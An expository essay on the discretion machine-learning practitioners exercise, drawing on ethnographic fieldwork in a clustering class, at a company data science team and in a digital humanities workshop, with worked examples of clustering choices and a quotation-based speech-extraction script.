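# How machine-learning practitioners use judgement when applying algorithms to data: evidence from ethnographic fieldwork

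## Rules, judgement and how fieldwork observes them

An algorithm is a fixed list of steps that turns an input into a result. In machine learning, a computer runs an algorithm on recorded examples to produce a program that can handle new cases, for instance by filtering mail or estimating which customers will leave. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers have used ethnography to study what is left for a person to decide when the steps are fixed and a computer carries them out. Ethnography means observing people at work or study over a long period, often while taking part, and recording what happens in field notes and interviews. The researchers have sat in university classes and joined company teams, and they report that the written procedure leaves a great deal for the person applying it to decide.

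To see where the decisions lie, suppose a bakery owner wants to know how many loaves to bake each day and has a notebook with a year of sales. A simple algorithm is to group the past days by weekday and by whether it rained, then average the sales in each group. Weekday and rain are the *features*, the measurable attributes that the algorithm uses. The notebook is the *training data*, the past examples. The result is a *model*, here a table of average sales for each kind of day. In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) make the same distinction between the algorithm, which is the general approach, and the model, which is the result of applying it to one dataset. Two bakeries that use the same algorithm will therefore have different models.

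Now suppose the notebook holds five dry Saturdays, with sales of 80, 84, 78, 82 and 40 loaves, and that the oven failed at nine in the morning on the last one. With that day included, the average is 364 divided by 5, or about 73. Without it, the average is 324 divided by 4, which is 81. Both calculations follow the algorithm, which specifies how to take an average but not whether to include a day with a broken oven. The Saturday with 84 sales may be suspect too. If the shelves were empty by noon and customers went away, the notebook's sales figure understates demand, which is what the owner cares about. *Discretion* is a choice of this kind, which the practitioner has to make because the written procedure does not settle it.

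The owner could add a rule that drops any day on which the oven failed, which would exclude one Saturday. But if the oven works at half heat until ten some weeks later, the owner will need another rule to decide whether that counts as a failure.

### Rule-bound and rule-based work

In *Data Vision*, Passi and Jackson (2017) argue that data analysis is rule-based rather than rule-bound. Rules structure the analyst's work but don't fully determine it, as they would if the work were rule-bound. They illustrate the distinction with an example from the sociologist Andrew Abbott.

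Abbott uses chess as an example. Anyone can write down how a pawn or a rook moves and teach it to a child, but the rules don't rank the moves they allow, such as White's twenty possible first moves. Opening and closing moves often look methodical. In between, players draw on knowledge and experience, and how they use any rule depends on the position of the pieces.

The comparison with chess shows only that the rules of the game are not a procedure for choosing moves, and that somebody has to supply whatever goes beyond them. It does not show that no such procedure could exist, since chess programs choose their moves by procedure and beat the best human players. The comparison also understates how much judgement data analysis requires. The rules of chess fix what a piece is and what counts as winning, whereas the baker has to decide, before averaging anything, which days count as ordinary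 and whether the aim is to avoid stale bread or empty shelves.

Passi and Jackson call the analyst's skill *data vision* and divide it into two parts. The first is the ability to organise and manipulate the world through data and algorithms, for example by seeing a year of trade as a table. The second is mastery of discretion about why, how and when to apply an established method, and when to improvise around it. A person with only the first ability would produce the figure of 73 loaves and bake that many. Passi and Jackson still see value in the rule-bound picture. Thinking of a method as pure rules helps students see its assumptions and limits, and lets them apply it to any other dataset of the same form, which they consider a great source of algorithmic strength. But they find the picture incomplete because it hides the work of making untidy data fit the method.

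They also borrow Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland's distinction between an organisational routine as people describe it, with its rule-like steps, and the routine as someone carries it out each time under particular conditions. The same distinction applies to algorithms, so even an exact description of an algorithm's steps leaves out how people carry them out in practice.

### Where the idea comes from

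The term adapts Goodwin's (1994) "professional vision", the socially organised ways of seeing that members of a profession share and that serve their particular interests. In the same patch of dirt, a farmer sees soil fit for certain crops and an archaeologist sees the stain left by a house post that rotted away long ago. To study how people learn to see this way, Goodwin filmed students at an American archaeological field school. One of their tasks was to record the colour of dirt by lifting a sample on a trowel, wetting it, and holding it under the viewing holes in a Munsell chart, a book of standard colour patches that archaeologists use worldwide.

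The students struggled, although few tasks look more rule-bound. The patches on the chart are glossy and dirt is not, so the two never look quite alike, and many samples fall between two patches. Two students with the same dirt and the same chart could disagree about the right category, but the form recorded only the colour entered, not the disagreement. Goodwin treats this loss as typical of coding schemes. The baker's table has the same defect, since an entry of 81 records nothing about the oven.

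The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made a broader claim about rules and action in her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985). She disputed the view, then common in cognitive science, that a plan in the actor's head directs purposeful action at every level of detail. The thesis opens with a contrast between two navigators, drawn from an article by Thomas Gladwin. The European navigator charts a course and works to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. The Trukese navigator can point towards the island at any moment but cannot describe the course.

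Suchman argued that all action, including the European navigator's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. People respond to circumstances that nobody could have listed beforehand, and they use plans as sketches before they act and as tidy accounts afterwards. Suchman uses the term *situated action* for action understood this way, as depending in essential respects on its circumstances. On this account, a plan is like a map, which can leave out most of the detail because, as Suchman observes, the traveller can also look at the terrain.

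Suchman argues that no writer, however patient, could put every detail into a set of instructions. The argument rests partly on an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel set for students. They had to write down a short conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, everything that the speakers had understood each other to mean. Garfinkel kept asking for more accuracy and clarity, and the students eventually gave up and called the task impossible. In Suchman's reading, they gave up because each explanation they wrote needed explaining too, so the list grew as they worked on it. Instructions have the same property, and Suchman concludes that every set of them relies on an unstated "etcetera" which the person following them has to fill in.

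This argument applies to people who interpret instructions, including those who prepare an algorithm's input and interpret its output. The algorithm's own steps can still be fixed. A computer that executes a finished program interprets nothing in Garfinkel's sense, and it will average the same five Saturdays to the same figure every time. The case for discretion in data analysis does not need Suchman's claim in full. It would be enough if the rules often left important decisions open, which observation can establish.

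Suchman's own observations were of people using a photocopier. Xerox advertised the machine as one that anybody could work by pressing a green button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 second edition of the book that grew out of the thesis, Suchman recalls having one of the copiers installed at the research centre and filming colleagues trying to use it. They had trouble too, and since they were scientists and engineers, lack of technical sophistication could hardly be the cause. Suchman put the difficulty down to their unfamiliarity with this particular machine. Other colleagues then built a computerised help system on the planning model, and a second set of films showed people, including eminent computer scientists, trying to use the copier with its help. Suchman concluded that better instructions would never remove the need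 for users to make sense of the machine for themselves. In the second edition, Suchman writes more generally that "prescriptive representations presuppose contingent forms of action that they cannot fully specify".

Suchman and Randall Trigg later took a similar approach to studying the people who build AI systems. Their chapter *Artificial intelligence as craftwork* (1993) follows two researchers at a whiteboard as they work out how to represent the behaviour that a program is to replicate. Suchman and Trigg describe this scientific work as "socially organized craftsmanship". The researchers were drawing up the representation themselves. Studies of the 1990s could not show what the craft would consist of in machine learning, where much of the representation comes from the data.

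### Two field sites

Discretion is hard to see from outside. The anthropologist Tim Ingold, whom Passi and Jackson quote, gives the example of a carpenter sawing planks. To an onlooker the carpenter seems to repeat one gesture, but the carpenter is adjusting each stroke to the wood. Someone who read only the finished report of a data analysis would see as little of the analyst's adjustments as the onlooker sees of the carpenter's, or less. Ethnographers are therefore interested in watching analysts while they work, including beginners, whose adjustments are not yet automatic.

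The first of the two main field sites is a large university on the US East Coast. In autumn 2014 one of *Data Vision*'s two authors enrolled as a student in a graduate machine-learning class, in a section of about 80 students, and took part for four months. A lesson on sorting dots into groups became the paper's first case. In spring 2015 the authors took part in three workshops at the same university on digital humanities, a field that applies computational methods to subjects such as literature and history. Each workshop lasted two hours and had nine to thirteen participants, who spent part of the time writing a short program to extract the characters' speech from English Gothic novels.

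Passi and Jackson chose classrooms because the two parts of data vision, which experts combine without visible effort, can be seen separately while people are still learning them. Much of what the workshop participants got wrong might show only that they were new to programming, and an experienced analyst would have avoided it. Passi and Jackson reply that learning to recognise and avoid beginners' mistakes is part of training, and that no list of rules had taught these students to do it. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether professionals face the same kind of decision or have procedures that settle it, and Passi and Jackson themselves call for studies of industry and research centres.

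The second site is a US e-commerce and new media company worth several billion dollars, which *Trust in Data Science* calls DeepNetwork. Samir Passi, the first author of both papers, worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017. DeepNetwork owns more than 100 companies in fields such as health, law and cars, and its central data science team built models for them. The team had between eight and eleven members, including Passi. During the six months, the researchers held more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, business analysts and executives, and filled more than 400 pages with field notes. Most of the published evidence comes from two of the team's projects. In one, the team tried to predict which customers would cancel a paid service, and in the other, which people with poor credit could get a car loan.

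The fieldwork at both sites took place before language models could write an analyst's code. The people the researchers watched made their choices by hand, or at least in front of each other, so those choices were easier to observe than they might be now.

### What taking part gains and distorts

DeepNetwork hired Passi for data science skill, through its ordinary technical and behavioural interviews. Everyone involved knew about the research. Participants signed consent forms and could withdraw at any point, or agree to appear in the field notes while refusing an interview. Only two people declined to be recorded. The company kept the right to decide what material the researchers could collect, but had no part in analysing it. The researchers also agreed not to copy the company's datasets or proprietary code, so outsiders cannot rerun the models.

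Working as a colleague brought Passi into conversations that a visitor would probably have missed. After about four weeks, Passi's daily talk with the other data scientists was mostly about technical problems and current projects. After about two months, Passi was leading two projects, neither of which appears in the published papers. But being an insider also made it harder to ask the questions an outsider would ask. When Passi asked data scientists to explain part of their everyday work for the record, they were often surprised and said things like "but, you knew that, right?"

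Passi and Jackson acknowledge that the business staff, by contrast, saw Passi as a member of the data science team and softened their criticism, saying for example that "your team did its best". Passi had to remind them that this was a research interview and promise not to pass anything on to the team or its managers. The business staff therefore probably complained about the models more mildly to Passi than they did among themselves. There is little reason to suspect exaggeration in the complaints that were recorded, some of which are blunt.

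Researchers usually get from several hundred pages of notes to a published finding by *coding*, which means attaching short labels to passages of notes and transcripts so that they can compare passages with the same label. *Trust in Data Science* uses two sorts of label. In-vivo codes come from the material and are often a participant's own phrase, while the researcher assigns open codes during the analysis. During the fieldwork, Passi and Jackson noticed that data scientists, project managers and business analysts gave different accounts of what was wrong with the same data and models, and they began to look for such friction deliberately. Afterwards they arranged all the material once by project and once by professional group. The first round of coding, with labels such as "intuition", "mess" and "verification", identified recurring tensions, and the second, with labels such as "testing"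 and "value", identified how people dealt with them. They compared cases with each other throughout, a practice known as constant comparison.

Ethnographers use the same kind of judgement they describe, and coding field notes is somewhat like matching dirt to a colour chart. Goodwin acknowledges in *Professional Vision* that filming involves judgement too, since even the position of the camera "constitutes a theory about what is relevant within a scene". Passi and Jackson organised their paper around trust, but say that standardisation, repair and invisible work also ran through their notes and could have served as themes. They chose their two projects because the tensions stood out in them, though they saw similar patterns in many others. The dated quotations and the sequence of events are more reliable than the themes. Fieldwork of this sort can establish that analysts face a certain decision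 and show how some of them made it. It cannot show how often the decision comes up across the profession.

### One company under two names

*Trust in Data Science* and *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) appear to report the same fieldwork under different company names, so the later paper is probably not confirmation from a second company. It describes six months with a firm called DataVector and a project on car loans at its subsidiary CarCorp. Both papers cover June to November 2017 and give the same counts of interviews, pages and photographs. Both quote an interview of 8 November 2017 in which a business analyst describes two people with the same age, income and housing payment but very different credit scores. Both also quote a field note of 13 June 2017 in which a data scientist says that a dealer "will simply kill the deal" when the score is below 500. Going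 by roles, dates and shared quotations, the names correspond as follows.

| Role | Name in the 2018 paper | Name in the 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company | DeepNetwork | DataVector |
| Subsidiary that sells car-loan enquiries to dealers | AutoServe | CarCorp |
| Data scientist on the loan project | Max | Alex |
| Business analyst at the subsidiary | Ray | Ron |
| Project manager at the subsidiary | Bart | Brian |
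| Director of data science | Martin | Cliff |
| Chief technology officer | Justin | Bill |
| Project manager of the data science team | Daniel | Marcus |

The two papers are one body of evidence because both draw on the same six months of notes. Where they agree about what happened at AutoServe, neither provides independent support for the other. Passi and Jackson look at how people came to trust or distrust a model, while Passi and Barocas look at how the team settled what the model should predict. Each paper supplies details of the loan project that the other leaves out.

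## Deciding what counts as similar

In autumn 2014, the machine-learning class that Passi and Jackson observed had a lesson on *clustering*, which means dividing items into groups so that items in the same group are more alike than items in different groups. The instructor showed a picture of scattered dots and asked how many clusters the students saw. Most said three. The instructor had expected this and showed a second picture with three clusters marked, then told the class that the number was actually unclear. "I haven't even told you what the similarity measure is," the instructor said, adding that they had all somehow assumed Euclidean distance. A *similarity measure* is a formula for calculating how alike two items are. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, so with this measure, dots that are closer together count as more alike.

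The instructor then showed other groupings of the same dots, two with two clusters and two with three. The students had learned that their measure of similarity was an assumption, but they were given nothing to replace it and kept using it. The instructor then defined a clustering algorithm as one that puts closer points together, and admitted that the class had not yet defined similarity exactly, "but it's intuitive, right?"

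Next the instructor drew eight dots on a graph and worked through a clustering algorithm by hand. Each dot starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges a cluster with the one most similar to it. In this exercise, the similarity of two clusters depended on the distance between their closest dots, one from each cluster. Judging by eye, the class paired dot 1 with dot 2 and dot 3 with dot 4, then paired off the other four. Some students measured the distance between the first two pairs from dot 1 to dot 3, and others from dot 2 to dot 4. The two distances looked the same, and the instructor accepted both answers. The class then compared the distances from dot 2 to dots 4, 5 and 7. Dot 5 was the closest, so they merged the first pair with dot 5's pair. They then merged the remaining two pairs, and a last merger put all eight dots in one cluster.

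The exercise never returned to the opening question of how many clusters there were. An algorithm that merges clusters until one is left produces a series of groupings, here from eight clusters down to one, and somebody has to choose where in the series to stop.

Nobody told the students what the dots or the axes stood for, and they didn't ask. This matters to Passi and Jackson because dots that could represent any data let students practise only the first half of data vision, and not discretion. Without labels, the students also could not judge the measure. If the dots are shops on a street map, distance on the page is roughly how far somebody has to walk. If they are patients plotted by age and blood pressure, a centimetre along one axis means something different from a centimetre along the other, and it is not obvious that the two should count equally.

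One lesson is weak evidence about a course, and a teacher explaining the steps of an algorithm has a good reason to leave out the context. This teacher had also begun by making the assumption explicit. Still, the lesson shows that a class can carry out a clustering algorithm correctly from start to finish without knowing what the data represent.

Teaching with pictures also encourages the idea that a cluster is a visible clump. Jacomy, Ficozzi and Munk, in *Sub-optimal Recall in Visual Cluster Retrieval*, dispute that idea for drawings of networks. The software that makes these drawings tends to place densely connected items close together, and people come to expect every cluster to look like a separate group of dots.

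### Distance between groups

The class used a rule that statisticians call *single linkage*, which measures the distance between two clusters by their closest members. *Complete linkage* uses their farthest members instead. According to Stanford's *Clustering*, the text of a 2026 statistics course, single linkage produces long, stringy clusters and complete linkage produces compact ones.

An example with six points on a line shows the difference. The points lie at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6.2, so the gaps between neighbours widen from left to right (1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6). The analyst repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only two are left.

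| Step | Single linkage merges | Distance | Complete linkage merges | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 with 1 | 1.0 | 0 with 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 with {0, 1} | 1.1 | 2.1 with 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 with {0, 1, 2.1} | 1.2 | 4.6 with 6.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.6 with {0, 1, 2.1, 3.3} | 1.3 | {0, 1} with {2.1, 3.3} | 3.3 |
| Result | five points and one | | four points and two | |

The two rules give different results at the second step. Under single linkage, the point at 2.1 is 1.1 away from the first pair, because the pair's nearest member is at 1. Under complete linkage it is 2.1 away, because the farthest member is at 0, so the point at 3.3 is now closer to it than the pair is. Either result can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. If the points are houses along a road and an infection spreads from neighbour to neighbour, a long chain may be what the analyst is looking for. Complete linkage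 is better suited to dividing customers into clothing sizes, because even the two most different people in a group need to be fairly alike.

The class also merged clusters in a different order from the standard algorithm. As the Stanford text describes it, each step of that algorithm merges the two closest clusters anywhere in the data, whereas the class took the dots in turn and merged each with its nearest neighbour. With single linkage, both procedures eventually make the same links, but the different order means that the groups partway through can differ. Suppose somebody takes the six points in turn from the right. They merge 6.2 with 4.6, then 3.3 with 2.1, then 1 with 0. On the second pass, the right-hand pair joins the middle pair, 1.3 away. That leaves the clusters {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6, 6.2}, whereas the textbook order would have left 6.2 on its own. The different order did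 no harm in the classroom, because the exercise continued until all eight dots were in one cluster.

### Units and features

Suppose the dots are people. A is 25 and earns 30,000 a year, B is 60 and earns 30,500, and C is 26 and earns 32,000. To find the straight-line distance between two people, the analyst squares the differences in age and income, adds the squares and takes the square root. The distance from A to B is √(35² + 500²), or about 501, and the distance from A to C is √(1² + 2,000²), or about 2,000. A's nearest neighbour is therefore B, who is 35 years older.

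If the analyst records income in thousands instead, the distance from A to B becomes √(35² + 0.5²), or about 35, and the distance from A to C becomes √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. A's nearest neighbour is now C, although nobody's age or income has changed.

The usual remedy is to *standardise* each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. This cancels out the unit. For these three people, standardising puts B slightly closer to A than C is, at 2.23 against 2.35. If a fourth person joins the data, aged 40 and earning 100,000, incomes spread so widely that a difference of 2,000 hardly counts, and C becomes much closer to A than B is, at 0.10 against 2.47. Standardising therefore makes similarity depend on who else is in the data instead of on the units. It also involves a judgement that a typical difference in age should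 count for as much as a typical difference in income.

The unit does not always matter this much. In *M50*, a module of a data science course at Dalhousie University, Rudzicz simulates 240 customers in three equal groups. Customers in these groups spend about 500, 1,500 and 3,000 dollars a year and visit about two, four and six times a month, respectively. The module uses *k-means*, a common algorithm in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*. The computer starts with k centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until no item changes cluster. Rudzicz warns that if spending is recorded in thousands of dollars, the clusters may mostly reflect the number of visits. In the module's results, though, the middle group's average spending only moves from 1,495 to about 1,640 dollars, and the other two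 averages move less. The groups differ in both visits and spending, so either feature is nearly enough to separate them. Changing the unit does more damage where groups overlap or where the features suggest different groupings, as they do for A, B and C.

Before choosing units, the analyst has to decide which features to include. In *Lecture 15* of the Stanford course, Udell (2026) tells students that "your features pick your clusters". The course's example describes 317 professional basketball players from the 2023–24 season by the share of their shots taken from each of five zones of the court. On this measure, Stephen Curry is close to Klay Thompson, a fellow shooter, at a distance of 1.27, and far from Russell Westbrook, at 3.66, although Curry and Westbrook are both listed as point guards. A star and a reserve who take the same share of their shots from each zone count as identical.

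The course then groups the same players twice more with the same algorithm, once by how many shots they took and once by how efficiently they scored. It compares the groupings using the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 when two groupings match exactly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The index is about 0.05 between the shot-location grouping and each of the others, and −0.01 between those two. This low agreement is unsurprising, since where players shoot and how often they shoot are different facts about them. Somebody could describe any of the three as a grouping of similar players, but a team replacing a specialist needs a different one from a team deciding what a contract is worth.

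### Whether mathematics can remove the choice

Analysts would have less to decide if they agreed on what a good clustering method must do and only one method did it. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) proved a result that seems to rule this out. The theorem concerns any method that takes the distances between all pairs of items and divides the items into groups. It sets three conditions that each sound reasonable.

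- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
- **Richness:** for every possible way of dividing the items, there is some set of distances for which the method returns it.
- **Consistency:** if distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the method still returns the same groups.

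Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three. Scale invariance applies when every distance changes in proportion, as when a map switches from miles to kilometres, but not to the switch to income in thousands, which shrank one feature and left the other unchanged.

Any two of the conditions can hold together. Single linkage satisfies a different pair depending on the rule for when to stop merging, and the six points show how the third condition fails.

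| Stop merging when | Condition that fails | What happens with the six points |
|---|---|---|
| two clusters are left | Richness | No distances can ever produce three clusters |
| the closest clusters are more than 1.5 apart | Scale invariance | The result is five and one, but doubling every distance leaves six separate points |
| the closest clusters are further apart than a fifth of the largest distance in the data | Consistency | 4.6 is on its own, but moving the last point from 6.2 out to 10 makes 4.6 join the four points to its left |

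In *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), Ackerman and Ben-David replied that Kleinberg's impossibility result is largely an artefact of how he set up the problem. They object to his consistency condition. They imagine data in six good clusters, then tighten each cluster and move the clusters apart, some much further than others, until the data form three obvious groups. The six clusters are no worse than before, but a division into three is now better. The consistency condition forbids a method from switching from six clusters to three.

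Ackerman and Ben-David propose to put the conditions on a *clustering-quality measure* instead, which scores a given division of given data. Consistency then requires only that tightening the clusters and moving them apart does not make the score worse. A fourth condition is that the score must depend only on the distances, not on which particular items are in which cluster. Ackerman and Ben-David prove that the original three conditions and this fourth are compatible by constructing measures that satisfy them all.

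They construct more than one score, however, and the scores can disagree, so an analyst who accepts all four conditions still has to choose one. For their *weakest link* score, the analyst finds the longest step needed to get between any two members of the same cluster by way of other members, and divides it by the shortest distance between clusters. A lower score is better. For the six points, five-and-one scores 1.3 divided by 1.6, or 0.81, and four-and-two scores 1.6 divided by 1.3, or 1.23. Their *relative margin* score uses one representative point from each cluster. For every other point, the analyst divides the distance to the nearest representative by the distance to the second nearest, then averages the results, using whichever representatives give the lowest average. Here five-and-one scores 0.40 and four-and-two scores 0.38, so the order narrowly reverses.

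The reply seems right that Kleinberg's theorem does not show clustering to be impossible or arbitrary. But both papers start from a given table of distances, and neither explains how to decide whether a year of age should count for as much as a thousand in income. Practitioners would still have to make that choice even if Kleinberg's three conditions were compatible.

### Checks on the number of groups

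In practice, analysts use rough checks, mostly to choose the number of clusters. The most common one for k-means is the *elbow method*. The analyst adds up the squared distances from all items to their cluster centres, plots the total against the number of clusters, and looks for a bend after which adding clusters reduces the total only slightly. The total always falls as clusters are added, so the method depends on a clear bend, which the plot for the basketball data didn't have.

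To calculate the *silhouette score*, the analyst finds each item's mean distance to the other members of its own cluster (*a*) and its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster (*b*). The item's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, so it lies between −1 and 1. An item alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The analyst then averages the scores over all items. For the six points, the split into four and two scores 0.48 and the split into five and one scores 0.26, because a score based on average distances tends to be higher for compact clusters. The silhouette is therefore a poor guide for an analyst who has good reason to look for chains.

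The silhouette score for the basketball players was highest at three clusters, but the course used five. With three, Curry would have shared a group with LeBron James and Jalen Brunson, who play quite differently, and a team looking for a particular kind of player needs finer groups. The choice depended on what the team wanted, which could not be calculated from the shots.

Clusters can also have a respectable silhouette score without being the ones somebody has in mind. Rudzicz runs k-means with three clusters on the flipper length and body mass of 333 penguins from three species and gets a score of 0.48. One cluster contains 85 Gentoos and no other species. The second contains the other 34 Gentoos, 30 Adélies and 23 Chinstraps, and the third contains 116 Adélies and 45 Chinstraps. This would be a failure if the aim was to recover the species, but perhaps not if it was to sort the penguins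 by size.

Another check is to run the algorithm again. K-means begins from random centres and can produce different clusters each time. Across ten runs on the basketball data, each from a single random start, the adjusted Rand index between pairs of runs averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.37 to 1. Keeping the best of ten starts reduces the variation, as the course recommends. The check relies on the assumption that a division which recurs reflects real groups. But clustering algorithms find structure even in pure noise, according to the Stanford text. K-means will divide an even spread of points too, and may well do so in much the same places every time.

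The course also compares k-means with a merging algorithm, gets an index of 0.57, and treats the broad agreement as evidence that the structure is in the data. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since both algorithms used the same five features and the same distance, and the course chose Ward's linkage rule for the merging algorithm because it minimises the same total of squared distances as k-means.

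Rudzicz adds two checks that depend on knowledge of the subject: whether somebody who knows the field would recognise the clusters, and whether the clusters help with a later task. These checks come closest to testing what the analyst wants to know, but they are also the easiest to pass by accident, because people are good at finding a name for almost any group. Rudzicz describes the choice of k as "part technical, part judgement".

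### What becomes comparable

Practitioners must turn each item into a *vector*, a list of numbers such as a player's five shot shares, before they can compute distances. Anything left out of the list has no effect on which items are close to each other.

Building such lists is a large part of some professionals' work. Seaver (2015), in *Parks and Recommendation*, draws on several years of fieldwork with academic and commercial developers of music recommenders in the United States. The developers talk about a "music space" in which similar songs lie near each other, and engineers spend much of their time producing it. According to Seaver, this work requires "effectively arbitrary choices" that depend on the developers' own interpretations. The paper is mostly about the metaphors they use. One worker who assessed the output of algorithms described the job as being a "data gardener", and many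 of the engineers saw online music as an unruly wilderness. The paper is therefore better evidence of how developers think about the space than of how they settle any one choice. It partly answers the worry about the classroom case, because these were working developers and the question of which songs are alike was still open for them.

Developers often let a program compute the numbers that represent words. *Word2vec*, the example used in *The Nooscope manifested*, uses a collection of texts to give each word a position in a space with several hundred dimensions. People then treat words that lie close together as similar in meaning. This removes the need to choose features one at a time, but someone still has to choose the texts and decide whether closeness in this space is the kind of similarity the task requires.

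Lee (2025), in *The practices and politics of machine learning*, turns observations like these into a field guide for ethnographers. The guide covers four moments in the making of a system: feature extraction, where developers select which aspects of the world are relevant; vectorisation, where they turn people and things into vectors; clustering; and data drift, where the data change over time. Lee calls them moments of translation, in which "technical work becomes political choice". As the clustering examples show, developers decide the respects in which people can be compared when they choose the numbers in a vector, and which people count as the same kind when they cluster the vectors. An organisation may then treat those people alike. The guide helps researchers find these decisions, but working out how much each one changes the outcome takes calculation as well as observation.

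The Stanford course does such a calculation with records of 6,172 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, a program used by courts in many US states, had scored them for their risk of being arrested again. The exercise sorts the defendants into three clusters twice, using different features each time. When the features are two COMPAS scores and the number of earlier convictions, the clusters range from low to high risk, and the share of Black defendants rises from 39% to 63% to 78%. When the features are age, earlier convictions and juvenile record, the clusters no longer follow that order. One consists of older people, averaging about 49 years old, another of young people with few convictions, and the third of young people with many convictions and long juvenile records, 68% of whom are Black.

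No court used these clusters, but if one did, the choice of features would change which people some defendants were grouped with. The clusters differ in racial make-up under both sets of features, even though neither set includes race. One reason, according to the Stanford text, is that age and the number of earlier convictions partly reflect decades of policing decisions that were not neutral about race.

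## Deciding what counts as one item of data

Someone has to decide what an item is before anyone can measure how alike two items are. The *unit of analysis* is what one item of data stands for. An analyst with a season of basketball records, for example, could compare players, teams, games or single shots. The choice is easy to miss when the data arrive as a table, because whoever built the table has already decided what each row means. The digital humanities workshops that Passi and Jackson observed started from books, so the participants had to choose the unit themselves.

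### Choosing the novels

The participants had different research interests, and not every text they might have wanted existed in digital form. They spent much of the first session discussing where to find digitised books, which file format to use and how to clean the files. While the convener was showing them the source code of an online novel, somebody noticed vertical bars inside words, as in "over|whelming" and "dis|tance". The printed book had split these words across two lines with a hyphen, and the computer had joined the halves with a bar, but the students suspected careless proofreading. One student asked how to tell good data from bad, and the group did not reach an answer. Others said that a person reading the book would spot such errors, but they wanted algorithms so that they could handle more text than anyone could read.

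By the end of the second session the group had settled on English Gothic novels, although only one student studied them. A complete set seemed easier to obtain than the alternatives. The convener remarked on how powerful "the allure of the available" was.

The group then had to decide which novels counted as Gothic. They could look for the word "Gothic" in the title, use a library's subject tags, or rely on literary scholars' judgement. These tests would produce different collections. Ann Radcliffe's *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, which the group later used as an example, does not have "Gothic" in its title. The group left the decision to one of the library's digital curators, who supplied 131 novels as plain-text files for the third session. Passi and Jackson do not give the curator's criteria, so readers cannot tell from their account whether a finding about these novels would hold under a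 different definition.

Convenience also led the group to books from a difficult period. Many Gothic novels date from the decades around 1800, and software for finding speech in fiction tends to struggle with books of that age. In *NightmareDiscourseBench*, Carroll, Kirilloff and Leigh (2026) mention an earlier program that did far worse on *Emmeline* (1788) than on the later novels in its test set. Specialists are also drawn to texts that are easily available. Carroll and colleagues built their own test collection from out-of-copyright books so that they could share the texts, and they list its concentration of nineteenth-century novels as a weakness.

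### A script that finds speech

One student asked whether they could make a separate file for each novel containing only the characters' own words. This changed the unit from a novel to a piece of speech, so the group needed a rule for recognising speech. They counted as speech whatever lay between a pair of quotation marks, and wrote a short Python script to apply this rule.

1. It reads the novel line by line, removes any blank space at the end of each line, and joins the lines into one long string of text.
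2. It cuts the string at every straight double quotation mark, which leaves a series of pieces in their original order.
3. It sets a switch to "not a quotation", on the assumption that the novel opens with narration.
4. It prints the first piece with its length and a label, N for narration or Q for quotation, according to the switch.
5. It flips the switch, moves to the next piece and repeats the last two steps until no pieces are left.

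Nothing in the script examines the words. A piece gets the label Q if an odd number of quotation marks come before it, and N otherwise. An invented passage shows what follows from this:

> The wind rose. "Who is there?" asked Clara. "Only the wind," said Hugh. She shut the door.

The table shows the script's output for this passage and for a copy in which a scanner missed the quotation mark after "there?".

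| Piece | All four marks present | Label | One mark missing | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wind rose. | N | The wind rose. | N |
| 2 | Who is there? | Q | Who is there? asked Clara. | Q |
| 3 | asked Clara. | N | Only the wind, | N |
| 4 | Only the wind, | Q | said Hugh. She shut the door. | Q |
| 5 | said Hugh. She shut the door. | N | | |

Four quotation marks divide a text into five pieces. When one mark is missing, every later piece gets the wrong label until a second error reverses the first. A single fault on page two of a novel could therefore swap the labels for nearly all of its narration and speech.

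An experienced programmer would probably have kept the paragraph breaks, which the script removes when it joins the lines. The switch could then reset to N at the start of each paragraph, so a missing mark would cause errors only in that paragraph.

### Odd and even counts

The students first tried the script on one novel from the set, and it found a single quotation mark. "Oh wow! That's it?" one of them said. They scrolled through the first twenty or so paragraphs and concluded that the script was working. This novel didn't put speech in quotation marks, and the one mark in the file was an error made by the software that converted the page images to text.

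Some students knew that certain authors mark speech with dashes instead of quotation marks. The group opened a few files at random and found dashes that marked speech, but also dashes that marked unfinished sentences or served as ordinary punctuation. A rule that looked for dashes would have collected a good deal of narration, so they decided to use only quotation marks, to keep things "relatively simple". The decision was reasonable for a two-hour exercise, but anyone who later used the files to compare how much characters talk would find almost no talk in the novels that mark speech with dashes.

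Next they changed the script to run on all the novels and report the number of pieces in each. The counts went up to about 600. Nobody knew how many to expect, but some students reasoned that the counts should be even because every quotation needs two marks, yet almost half were odd. They opened five of the novels with odd counts and were puzzled to find an even number of quotation marks in each.

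A student solved the puzzle with a passage from *Udolpho* in which the words "he would say" interrupt a remark by St. Aubert. The passage has four quotation marks, and splitting the text at them gives five pieces. The group had been confusing the number of marks with the number of pieces. An even number of marks always gives an odd number of pieces, so the odd counts were right and the even counts were suspect. The group looked through some of the novels with even counts and found more scanning errors, formatting problems and differences in authors' styles. The session ended soon afterwards, and they still had no script that could reliably extract the speech.

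The corrected test is still weak. A novel with no quotation marks comes out as one piece, an odd number, so it passes even though the script has missed all its speech. A novel that has lost two marks also passes. If the invented passage also loses the mark after "wind,", the script returns three pieces and treats Hugh's words as narration.

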